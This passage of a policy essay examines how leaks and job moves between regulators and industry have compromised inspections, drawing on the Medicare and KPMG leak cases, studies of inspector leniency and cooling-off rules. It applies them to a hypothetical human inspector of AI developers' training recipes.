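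Between 2009 and 2014 Blaszczak passed what he learned to analysts at Deerfield Management, a health-care hedge fund. Prosecutors said Deerfield made more than $7 million from trading on the information and paid Blaszczak over $800,000 in consulting fees. A manager at another fund, Visium, made about $330,000 from a tip about cuts to payments for home health care.

Both CMS and Deerfield had rules against this. A Medicare official testified that the government frequently trained its staff not to share market-moving information, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Official Says He Reacted to Rate Leaks With ‘Extreme Anger’* (2018). Deerfield reviewed research firms' policies only when it first hired them, then relied mostly on its own employees to raise problems, and they had plenty of warning. The SEC's *Hedge Fund Adviser Charged for Inadequate Controls to Prevent Insider Trading* (2017)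 cites an email in which Blaszczak said he had "heard from a reliable cms source" that a regulation was coming.

The investigation of Visium seems to have exposed the leak. Christopher Plaford, the fund manager who traded on the home health tip, agreed to cooperate with prosecutors and named Blaszczak in court as his source, as Raymond reported for Reuters.

Deerfield settled with the SEC in August 2017 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid back the fees it had earned on the illegal trades, about $714,000, plus interest and a $3.9 million penalty. A jury convicted four men in 2018, though none of the convictions ultimately stood. Worrall was sentenced to 20 months in prison, Blaszczak to a year and a day, and Theodore Huber and Robert Olan, the Deerfield partners who had used the tips, to three years each.

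### The 2022 ruling on "property"

The jury had acquitted all four men of the standard form of insider trading. The convictions were instead under laws against taking money, property or a "thing of value", so the appeal depended on whether the government's plans for Medicare payments counted as any of these. The federal appeals court for New York ruled in 2019 that they did.

The Supreme Court undermined that answer in 2020 in Kelly v. United States, a case about New Jersey officials who had closed lanes leading to a busy bridge to punish a mayor who would not support the governor. The Court held that this was not property fraud, because the officials had misused their power to regulate the road but had not set out to take anything the government owned. The Justice Department then changed its position on the Medicare case and asked the courts to drop most of the charges.

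The Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one in *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022). The majority treated CMS's plans for payment rates as part of the agency's regulatory power, not as its property, because CMS does not sell the plans and can still adopt, change or abandon a planned rate after a leak. The leak also costs the government no money directly.

The court distinguished two older cases that had gone the other way. In one, a newspaper reporter had leaked the contents of forthcoming columns to share traders. The columns were the publisher's property because its business was gathering and selling information. In the other, a drug dealer had tried to buy the names of government informants. Those names had value to the drug enforcement agency itself, because a leak could ruin its investigations and endanger people. The dissenting judge would have upheld the Medicare convictions.

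The majority did not hold that leaking was lawful, and it left prosecutors free to retry Blaszczak, Huber and Olan for conspiring to defraud the United States, a charge that does not depend on the leaked information being property. But Bloomberg Law's *US to Drop Charges Against Three in Government Insider Case* (2023) reported that prosecutors agreed in July 2023 to drop those charges too. They had already dropped the case against Worrall.

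In the KPMG case, the trial judge had reasoned that the inspection lists were valuable to the PCAOB because it had spent time and money making them. Prosecutors abandoned that argument on 31 July 2023 in a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the Second Circuit. They conceded that the lists, like the Medicare plans, had only regulatory value, and asked the court to dismiss the convictions of Middendorf and Wada. The court sent the cases back for dismissal that December.

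The four who had pleaded guilty then asked the trial court to erase their convictions, and it did. Holder was the last, in March 2024, after she had served her sentence. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that she had also admitted conspiring to defraud the SEC, which the property ruling did not affect. The judge erased that conviction too, partly because the jury had acquitted Middendorf and Wada of the same charge and he did not want to leave her worse off for pleading guilty.

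The professional and financial penalties lasted better, including KPMG's $50 million settlement. All six lost the right to practise before the SEC, and most lost or gave up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). Scott Marcello, KPMG's former vice chair for audit, agreed to pay $100,000 for failing to stop the scheme. A tools-only regulator could rely on similar penalties if it licensed its inspectors, since it could revoke a licence without proving theft.

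A training recipe is much more likely than an inspection list to count as property, because it belongs to a company that spent money developing it and profits from keeping it secret. Prosecutors could therefore name the developer as the victim instead of the regulator, and they should make sure to do so. In a related case, an employee of the agency that insures US bank deposits took documents on how four large banks could be wound up in a crisis, and the government treated the documents as its own property. After the Supreme Court's decision, the government concluded that her case was not meaningfully different from the Medicare one and stopped trying to restore her conviction.

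A tools-only regulator would also have its own secrets, such as which training runs it planned to examine and the contents of its draft reports. Suppose one of Tully's colleagues warned the tax developer in February that she would ask for the reward code in March. The developer would have a month to remove the tax-filing tasks from its files. Under the ruling, the warning would probably not be property fraud, and trade secret law would not cover it because the developer would not be learning a competitor's secrets. A tools-only law should make it a crime to leak the regulator's plans and findings, whoever owns them.

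The regulator could also make advance warning less useful. KPMG now locks its electronic working papers within two business days of a report, instead of 45 days. A developer could similarly send the regulator a digital fingerprint of its training records at the end of each run. This is a short code computed from the files that no longer matches if anyone changes them. The tax developer could still hide a whole set of tasks from the start, but it could not edit the records without detection once it knew Tully was coming.

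### Job moves, safeguards and detection

| Leak | Job move | Main safeguards | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB to KPMG | Sweet and Holder joined KPMG; Wada hoped to | Secrecy rules; inspection choices withheld from firms | A KPMG partner became suspicious |
| New York Fed to Goldman Sachs | Bansal joined Goldman | Legal ban on using the papers; restriction on work for one bank | Goldman's own investigation |
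| FDA to Liang's share accounts | None | Password-protected system; financial declarations | Investigators traced the trades |
| CMS to Blaszczak and hedge funds | Blaszczak had left CMS years earlier; he offered to help Worrall find a job | Staff training; Deerfield's compliance policies | A fund manager cooperated with prosecutors |

As far as the public record shows, no regulator was the first to notice its own leak. At KPMG and Goldman, people inside the company that received the secrets raised the alarm. The KPMG leak lasted less than two years and the Goldman leak a matter of months. The drug and Medicare leaks each lasted about five years and came out through investigations of share trading. Four cases, all of them leaks that somebody caught, can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a tools-only regulator should make it easy for a rival's employees to report a suspicious idea,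 perhaps with a reward.

Limits on inspectors' later jobs would have helped in only some of these cases. Sweet copied files before leaving for KPMG, and a ban on joining the firm would have removed his reason to copy them. But Wada, Gross and Worrall all leaked while still working for their regulators. Blaszczak had left CMS about four years before the scheme began, far longer than most restrictions on former officials last. Even if Tully waited a year before joining the rival, she could still phone a former teammate who was inspecting somebody else.

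The regulator therefore has to watch the people who stay as well as those who leave. It could require inspectors to report any request for information from a former colleague. It could also cut off an inspector's access to files as soon as they start looking for another job, so that nobody can copy confidential files on their last day, as Sweet did. The PCAOB has since tightened the security of its internal data and set up an ethics tip line.

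### Why a training recipe would be harder to trace

Most of the secrets in these cases were dates and decisions, which soon lost their value. Wada's 2016 list was most useful during the few weeks before KPMG locked its files, and Liang's knowledge was worthless once the FDA announced its decision. The insiders and their contacts had to act quickly, so investigators could compare the date of a meeting or a computer search with the date of a trade. Tully sees the reward method in March and suggests it in November. The method might still be useful a year later, so an investigator would learn nothing from the delay.

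Using these secrets also left records. Brokers record every trade, Sweet and his colleagues emailed one another about the lists, and Bansal's papers ended up on a desk. Tully could use what she knows just by speaking for a minute in a meeting at her new job. Her reward might be an ordinary salary rather than $3.77 million in a relative's account, which someone could question.

An inspection list is hard to get right by chance. Suppose KPMG had 100 clients that the PCAOB might inspect and guessed 13 of them at random. The chance of naming exactly the right 13 would be:

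1 ÷ C(100, 13) ≈ 1 in 7,000,000,000,000,000

Here C(100, 13) is the number of ways to choose 13 clients from 100. KPMG had hired a consultant to predict the PCAOB's choices. The consultant could have done far better than chance, but a perfect list would still have been strong evidence of a leak. By contrast, the rival in the earlier invented example had a 30% chance of discovering Tully's reward method without her.

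That difference would also affect whether anyone reported her. The KPMG partner became suspicious because Sweet seemed to know something that only the PCAOB could have told him. What Tully passed on would look to her new colleagues like the kind of good idea the company had hired an experienced researcher to produce.

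## Whether the hope of a later job changes an inspector's findings

If Joan Tully softened her report in the hope of a job, it would be hard to prove from that report alone. But with records on hundreds of inspectors, researchers can compare the decisions of those who later joined the industry with the decisions of those who stayed.

### Two predictions

A common prediction is that inspectors go easy on companies that might hire them. The company doesn't have to promise anything. In a model by De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), hiring former regulators is a public signal that a company will reward lenient ones. If the tax developer hired two of its past inspectors at high salaries, Tully could infer that going easy on the company might get her a similar job.

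The opposite prediction is that the hope of a later job makes inspectors more thorough. If companies hire former inspectors for their skill, an ambitious inspector has a reason to find what others miss. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, described two ways this could help the public. The skills that industry values may also make someone a better inspector, and she may inspect more aggressively to show that she has them.

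Che adds that even a corrupt inspector may do some good, because she must find a problem before she can offer to keep quiet about it. Suppose Tully would find hidden training tasks in 30% of inspections with ordinary effort, and in 80% if she hoped to make a deal over them. If the developer agrees to a deal half the time and she reports the tasks otherwise, the public hears about them in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of inspections, up from 30%. The public does worse only if more than 62.5% of the attempted deals succeed. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would be unwise to rely on such deals failing.

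*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) finds that the prospect of later jobs can also improve a public utility's performance. In its model, regulators and managers respond to each other's past conduct, so the result has less bearing on an inspector who visits a developer for a few months.

### Where drug regulators go

Many drug regulators later work for the industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, studied 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 15 of the 26 who left the agency later worked or consulted for drug and biotechnology companies. The true number may be higher, because Bien and Prasad could not trace eight of the reviewers (Mezher, 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*).

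In 2018 the journal Science identified 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on a set of 28 drug approvals and then left for new jobs. Eleven of them were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. One former official, Jeffrey Siegel, oversaw the approval of Genentech's arthritis drug Actemra in 2010 and joined the company months later. Siegel has said the timing was coincidental, and he appears to have followed the rules.

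The same investigation covered 107 outside doctors who had voted on the drugs as advisers. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 each in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve, or from competitors. Seven received more than $1 million.

Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter studied more senior people, the political appointees at the US Department of Health and Human Services. Of the 766 people in their sample, appointed between 2004 and 2020, 32% left for industry, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of “Revolving Door” in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave*. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the share was 53%.

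None of these three counts shows bias. Bien and Prasad's analysis found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*, although Prasad worried that a reviewer considering a move to industry might want "to be agreeable". Kanter said that she still had to study whether the moves affect decisions. The count of 15 cancer drug reviewers who went to industry would be the same whether they had been the strictest in the office or the most lenient. In separate work that Science cites, Kanter found that advisers with financial ties only to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for approval than advisers with ties to several companies. That comes closer to showing bias, but it concerns money rather than the hope of a job.

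### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

Patent examiners provide the clearest evidence of favouritism. They decide which inventions get a US patent, and many of them leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from a firm they liked.

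Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lowest estimate accounts for how generous each examiner was overall and how often each firm succeeded with other examiners.

There could be an innocent explanation. An examiner might come to respect a firm's work, grant it more patents for that reason and then apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that this would not explain:

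- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, by about 5 percentage points. These firms never hired them but plausibly could have.
- The favour to future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak years, when fewer firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they tended to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

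The patents also seem to have been weaker. Those granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. Examination normally adds about 65 words of narrowing language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but future employers had to add 12 to 14 fewer words. There is no evidence of explicit deals in the data, and Tabakovic and Wollmann think tacit understandings are more likely, since an examiner about to ask a firm for a job would not want to annoy it.

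Patents that the departing examiners granted to other firms received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents did. This would fit examiners who were skilled in general but lenient where it might help them.

### Credit analysts

Credit-rating agencies show the same mixture. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and their analysts often leave for companies or banks whose debt they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, used other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark. If an analyst's rating of a future employer rises relative to the benchmark before the move, a change in the company's finances is unlikely to explain it, because the other agencies would have seen that change too. The researchers found inflated ratings for future employers and no sign of inflation for other companies. The effect is small,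 roughly a tenth of a standard deviation by Tabakovic and Wollmann's reckoning.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied 24,406 ratings that 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's gave to securities backed by bundles of loans between 2000 and 2009. Over a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected each rating. A separate team made the corrections, so the analysts could not hide their mistakes.

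An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 78% more likely to join one of these banks. Talent could explain that, so Kempf also looked at how the same analyst's work changed as the chance of a bank job rose and fell. A one standard deviation rise in that chance improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, which suggests that analysts worked harder when they had more to gain. However, a bank was also more likely to hire analysts who were optimistic about its securities.

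The risk of bias seems highest in the months just before a move. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kempf found that analysts became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) similarly reports that stock analysts became more optimistic about a company in the year before they joined it.

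### Securities lawyers, drug reviewers and audit inspectors

The best evidence that ambition makes people strict comes from lawyers at the SEC. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. Nearly a third of them left for private law firms, and those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been noticeably tougher. An earlier version of the study, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), compared lawyers who joined a typical firm with those who joined one at the 75th percentile for such work. Damages were 28% higher in the second group's cases, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely.

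SEC lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency, as did those in cases where the defence firm employed many former SEC staff. The study covers only cases that the SEC filed, so it would miss any favour a lawyer did for a future employer's client by dropping an investigation. An AI inspector could do a similar favour when deciding which files to open.

The hope of an industry job may affect senior and junior drug reviewers differently. *The FDA Revolving Door*, a doctoral dissertation by Yang (2023), linked 724 FDA reviewers to 1,121 applications for new drugs between 2009 and 2019. About a fifth of the reviewers left for drug companies that had submitted applications in that period. Yang found no evidence that they approved drugs more readily. But drugs reviewed by senior staff who later left for industry had more reports of harmful side effects, which Yang attributes to less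 rigorous reviews. Junior staff who later left took longer over their reviews, which Yang interprets as extra effort. Both measures are indirect. For example, a review may take longer because the application is difficult.

Yang suggests that junior reviewers have time to show their skill but little power to do favours, and that the reverse is true of senior reviewers. If so, a regulator might worry more about the manager who approves an inspector's report than about the inspector who reads the reward code.

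Research on the PCAOB concerns what happens after its staff move to audit firms. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that firms hired more former PCAOB staff after bad inspections, and that the firms' results then improved, mostly in the year after the hire. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, an account of the working paper, puts the sample at 104 hires and 2,361 inspections. Leaked inspection lists like those at KPMG would probably have helped sooner, so the delay suggests that the new staff were teaching their colleagues to do better audits.

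That is good news for investors, but it does not show whether the inspectors had been lenient before they left. It would also be less welcome in AI, because an audit inspector who teaches a firm what the regulator expects does not harm its competitors, whereas Tully could use the tax developer's secret to improve the rival's work.

### Why the results differ

The effect depends partly on who does the hiring, since toughness can help an inspector's job prospects when the future employer doesn't suffer from it. A patent examiner who rejects an application disappoints the law firm that filed it. But an SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages from a company may impress the opposing law firm, which earns its fees from companies that fear the SEC.

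Whether anyone checks the work also matters. Moody's corrections gave analysts a record of accuracy that a bank could use in hiring. At the patent office, by contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' review of examiners' decisions as mostly a rubber stamp.

| Inspector | Later employer | Does toughness hurt that employer? | Check on individual decisions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
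| Patent examiner | Law firm that files applications | Yes | Weak | Lenient to the later employer |
| Credit analyst at Moody's | Bank that sells rated securities | Yes, on its own securities | Separate team corrects ratings | More accurate overall, but optimism about one bank helps with a job there |
| SEC lawyer | Law firm that defends companies | Not directly; it may bring in clients | Courts and public records | Mostly tougher, with some leniency |
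| FDA reviewer | Drug company | Yes, on its own drugs | Later reports of side effects | Senior leavers less rigorous, junior leavers slower and perhaps more thorough |
| AI inspector | Developer | Yes, if she inspected it | Weak if redactions hide the evidence | No statistical study yet |

More recent work has not produced a single answer either. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) concludes that the merits of the revolving door can vary by agency. But the studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because job prospects can make people work harder in general while also tempting them to favour a particular employer. A study that looks at only one of these effects will miss the other.

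### What this means for AI inspectors

AI inspection looks more like patent examination than securities enforcement, because the company that might hire the inspector is often the company she inspects. Three features of the AI industry make it more tempting for her to favor that company.

An SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and having so few possible employers can make a mild report a better career move for an inspector. As an invented example, suppose a mild report would raise Tully's chance of an offer from the tax developer by 10 percentage points, but lower her chance with every other employer by 1 point because they would notice the weak work. With 20 other employers, she would lose 0.2 expected offers and gain 0.1, so the mild report would hurt her prospects. With only four others, she would lose 0.04 and still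 gain 0.1, so it would help them.

Secrecy further weakens the incentive to be strict. The analysts Kempf studied could impress any bank because their ratings were public. If the developer redacts Tully's best evidence, the developer may be the only employer that knows how good her work was.

The pay gap is also large. Patent examiners with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a law firm might pay them $100,000 or more, or up to $160,000 if they had a law degree. This gap was apparently enough to influence their decisions. A government AI inspector could face a similar gap in salary alone, and developers also offer shares.

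*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (ProMarket, 2023) describes a study of 22 million federal employees' records from across the US government. Restrictions on later jobs start to apply when an employee's salary passes a threshold, and the study found that an unusual number of people stay just below it. Those people pursue fewer enforcement actions. The effect is concentrated in agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent contact with high-paying industries. In those agencies, about a third of regulators stay below the threshold, giving up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. A tools-only regulator could easily have those three features.

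Finally, many findings in AI rest on judgement. Yang found no effect on whether reviewers approved a drug, which everyone can see, but did find an effect on how rigorously they reviewed it. An AI inspector who wanted a job would probably not deny that a training task existed, but she might not look very hard for others.

The hope of a later job can still make an inspector stricter. Developers need people who can find faults in their models, and an inspector known for missing them would be a poor hire for a safety team. If Tully hopes for a job at the rival, she also has less reason to be lenient with the tax developer. Based on the evidence from patents and ratings, a regulator should expect ambitious inspectors to do most of their work well but to be least reliable when they inspect companies they hope to join.

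### Moves from AI evaluators to industry

The known cases in AI are ordinary career moves, except for that of the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment. Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under Kelly, the institute signed agreements in August 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI.

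Paul Christiano, former head of AI safety at the same institute, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Tomek Korbak went from Anthropic to the UK AI Security Institute and then to OpenAI, which later fired him. His dispute with OpenAI over his contact with METR suggests that former government evaluators do not always become compliant employees. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity.

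In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. They had not been inspecting anyone's training recipe, but someone who had would be very useful to such a company, because the task environments and reward code that Tully reads are close to what it sells. A rule that covered only jobs at developers would not apply to a job there.

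Nothing public suggests that any of these people softened a finding or passed on a secret. Kelly and Sunak ran organisations and did not test models themselves, and a change of government gave Kelly another reason to leave. Nobody has published a full count of such moves, so it is unclear how common they are.

People move in the other direction too. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior technical jobs. The evidence on such hires is more reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, though on a smaller sample. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research in which regulators favoured their former employers, but less as time passed.

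### How a regulator could find out

AI will not have a study like the one on patents for a long time, because there are too few inspections. Suppose that inspectors normally give a developer the benefit of the doubt on 60% of disputed points, and that the hope of a job raises this to 68%, an increase of about the size found among patent examiners. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher would need this many independent decisions from each group:

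(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 560

That means 560 disputed points decided by inspectors who later joined the developer and 560 by inspectors who didn't. An evaluator as small as METR would take many years to produce that many.

A regulator could learn faster by copying a practice at Moody's, where a separate team rechecked the ratings. A second inspector, who had not seen Tully's conclusions, would judge a sample of the same files, and the regulator would record each disagreement and where Tully later went to work. Because both inspectors would judge the same evidence, differences between developers' files would not distort the comparison, so the regulator would need fewer cases. The sample would have to include some files that Tully had chosen not to open.

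## Restrictions on an inspector's next job

Rechecking a sample of Joan Tully's files might reveal that she had softened her report, but it wouldn't stop her from using the reward method she remembers when she starts work at the rival. A cooling-off period could address both problems, and several professions already have one. But lawmakers mostly wanted to stop inspectors from doing favours for the companies they inspect, so most of these rules would leave Tully free to join a competitor.

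### Auditors, bank examiners and former officials

Under Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant worked at the firm and took part in the company's audit in the year before the new audit begins. The SEC extended the rule to anyone who oversees the company's financial reporting, with an exception for most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit. An auditor who changes jobs breaks no law, but the firm loses a client and the company has to find another auditor.

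This would be a risky rule to copy for AI. If Tully worked for METR and the tax developer hired her to run its compliance department, METR could not inspect the developer for a year. A developer with something to hide might hire her just to keep METR out, since it would only have to pay her salary.

The rule for senior bank examiners binds the individual. Congress passed it in 2004, after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank had gone to work for Riggs, which was later fined over failures to prevent money laundering. It covers anyone who had lead responsibility for a bank during at least two of their last twelve months as an examiner. For a year after leaving, they cannot take pay from that bank or its parent company as an employee, director or consultant. Anyone who breaks the rule can be banned from banking for up to five years, fined, or both. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended its own version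 to deputies and team leaders. An examiner can still join a competing bank the day after resigning.

The main US criminal law on former officials, section 207 of the federal criminal code, mostly restricts lobbying. An official who worked personally on a case involving a particular company can never represent anyone else before the government in that case. Senior officials also cannot lobby their old agency for a year. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five for a wilful breach. But former officials can take almost any job and advise their new employer privately, which is how an FDA official could oversee the approval of Actemra and join its maker months later. Officials who handle contracts worth more than $10 million face a tougher rule and cannot take pay from the contractor for a year.

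Britain's rules come closer to protecting a training recipe. Its Business Appointment Rules apply to civil servants for up to two years after they leave, usually one year for less senior posts. Junior staff must ask permission for a new job if, among other things, their work gave them access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. Their department can then impose a waiting period or forbid them to work on certain subjects.

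Enforcement is the weak part of the British system. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised on the most senior moves, could criticise people publicly but not punish them. The government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission now deals with senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards deals with former ministers, who may have to repay severance pay after a serious breach. Tully would probably be too junior for either, so her own department would decide her case.

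### Why both kinds of employer matter

A ban on joining the tax developer would reduce Tully's temptation to please it, but would not protect its recipe, because the developer already has it. To protect the recipe, a rule has to keep her from working for rivals while the information is still valuable.

If a regulator barred an inspector only from joining rivals of the developer she inspected, she would have more reason to write a mild report, because for a year that developer would be the only AI developer able to hire her. The regulator therefore needs to bar her from jobs at both the developer and its rivals. This would exclude her from most of the industry, so it is important to keep the bans short and to pay her while she waits.

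The regulator would also have to decide which companies count as rivals. A maker of medical imaging tools may have no use for a method of training agents to file tax returns, while a start-up that sells training environments could use it immediately. The ban should therefore cover work in which the secret could be useful, whether or not the two companies sell competing products.

The restriction should also cover takeovers. If a rival developer bought an evaluator, much as OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, all the evaluator's inspectors would have a new employer without changing jobs.

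### Court orders for people who read a rival's code

Patent lawsuits are the closest model. A company that sues a competitor may need to examine the competitor's source code, so courts let a few outsiders read it under strict conditions. According to a WIPO guide to patent cases, the owner usually makes the code available for inspection instead of handing over copies. The court may also impose a "prosecution bar", which temporarily stops people who have read the confidential material from helping to obtain patents. Otherwise, a lawyer might read the competitor's plans and then draft a client's patent to cover them.

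The leading decision is the Federal Circuit's *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), which concerned lawyers rather than technical experts. Deutsche Bank objected when a trial judge exempted the other side's lead lawyer, Charles Macedo, from a bar that applied to his colleagues. The appeal court set out a test and sent the question back to the trial court. It accepted that even well-intentioned people find it hard to keep what they have learned out of later work, the same difficulty Tully would have in November.

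Under that test, which *The Federal Circuit Issued New Standards for Application of Patent Prosecution Bar* (2010) quotes from the decision, the party asking for a bar must show that four things reasonably reflect the risk: the information that triggers the bar, the activities it forbids, its duration and its subject matter. The court decides on exemptions lawyer by lawyer, partly based on whether the lawyer is likely to influence the client's competitive decisions.

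If Tully read the reward code, she might be barred from designing training for agents until a year after she last saw it, though she could still work on image recognition. Reading the developer's staffing plans would not trigger the bar. If she had read only one harmless file, she could ask for an exemption.

Courts often choose narrow bars. In a satellite communications case, the Northern District of California approved a two-year bar on patent work that still allowed people to teach, develop products or work for other companies in the industry. That would be far too weak to protect a training recipe, because Tully would use the recipe to develop the rival's product. Courts still use such bars. In *Seoul Semiconductor Co., Ltd. v. Technical Consumer Products, Inc.*, filed in 2024, the District of Delaware found one proper.

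Technical experts can face wider limits. The protective order in the Northern District of California's *MCU Clocking Solutions Inc. v. Microchip Technology Inc* (2015) excludes any expert who works for a competitor of either side or expects, when hired, to do so. But an expert who truthfully says in March that she has no such plans could still accept a competitor's offer in September.

In another federal case, about blood-oxygen monitors, one company wanted an expert to agree not to research, design or develop competing products. The other side wanted the agreement to allow research and expire after two years. The judge found that the expert's continuing work with competitors created a risk of unintentional disclosure, and that nobody had shown he was irreplaceable. An agreement of this kind would suit AI inspectors better than a patent bar.

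These orders have two advantages over most cooling-off laws. They apply to anyone who reads the material, whatever their rank or employer, and a judge can punish a breach as contempt of court. A tools-only regulator could impose similar orders before an inspection, with an appeal to a court.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Length | What it prevents | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 206 | Audit firm | One year | Auditing a company whose finance leaders recently worked on its audit | Firm loses the audit; SEC penalties |
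| US rule for senior bank examiners | Examiner | One year | Paid work for the examined bank | Industry ban of up to five years, a fine, or both |
| US criminal code, section 207 | Former official | One year to life | Mainly lobbying the government | Prison or a fine |
| UK Business Appointment Rules | Former civil servants and ministers | Up to two years | Depends on the case; can include work for a competitor | Mostly publicity; ministers may have to repay severance |
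| Patent litigation bars | Lawyers and sometimes experts who read the secrets | Often two years | Patent work, or sometimes product development, in the same field | Contempt of court |

### How long the wait should last

The right length depends on how quickly a recipe loses its value. Suppose it loses half every six months. The share left after t months is then:

2^(−t/6)

After 12 months, 25% of the value remains, and after 24 months about 6%. The second year removes much less value than the first, but Tully's pay is the same in both years.

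Suppose the tax developer's secret is worth $50 million, and there is a 5% chance that Tully would pass it on if she joined the rival immediately. The expected loss is 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million. A 12-month wait cuts that to $625,000, a saving of almost $1.9 million. If paying her for the year costs $400,000, the wait is good value. A second year would save about $470,000 more for another $400,000, which is hardly worthwhile. After about 19 months, each extra month costs more than it saves.

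| Time for the recipe to lose half its value | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months | Longest wait worth paying for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 12 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19 months |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% | 25 months |

The answer depends more on Tully's honesty. If the recipe loses half its value every six months, lowering the chance that she would pass on the secret from 5% to 1% cuts the longest wait worth paying for from 19 months to about five. Nobody knows the true chance. The calculation also holds only if she keeps quiet while she waits, but she could phone the rival on her first day of leave.

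Six months is an assumption, but some evidence supports it. Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. If a company can catch up that quickly without the leader's training recipe, the recipe has probably lost much of its value by then. However, two models can perform equally well for different reasons, and a record of failed experiments may stay useful for longer than the method that worked.

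Recipes may also be losing value faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, according to Bot Mutiny. If a recipe's value falls in step with progress, one that used to lose half its value in six months would now do so in three. But a lead of a few months may be worth more when progress is fast, which would justify a longer wait before an inspector's next job.

The wait should start when Tully last sees the secrets rather than when she resigns. If she finishes with the reward code at the end of March and moves to work without confidential material, the recipe will have lost half its value by the end of September. If she resigned then, a 12-month rule would require only six months of paid leave. An inspector who goes straight from inspecting one developer to inspecting the next would restart the wait each time, so anyone planning to leave should stop inspecting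 some time before resigning.

### California's ban on non-compete agreements

A developer cannot impose this wait through Tully's contract if she works in California. State law voids almost any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the ban has applied wherever the person signed the contract, and an employer breaks the law just by asking an employee to sign such a clause. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all have their main offices in the San Francisco Bay Area.

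California also voids narrower clauses. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had made a tax manager, Raymond Edwards, promise that for 18 months after leaving he would not serve clients he had worked for. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court held that the promise was void, even though it left him free to do the same work for anyone else. A contract that let Tully join the rival but kept her off agent training would face the same objection. Trade secret law would not supply the restriction either, because under the Defend Trade Secrets Act a court cannot restrict her new job merely because of what she knows.

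In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, adopted a rule that would have extended California's approach nationwide by banning nearly all non-compete agreements. A Texas court struck it down that August, before it took effect. In September 2025 the commission dropped its appeal and said it would challenge unfair agreements case by case, so whether a non-compete is enforceable still depends mostly on state law.

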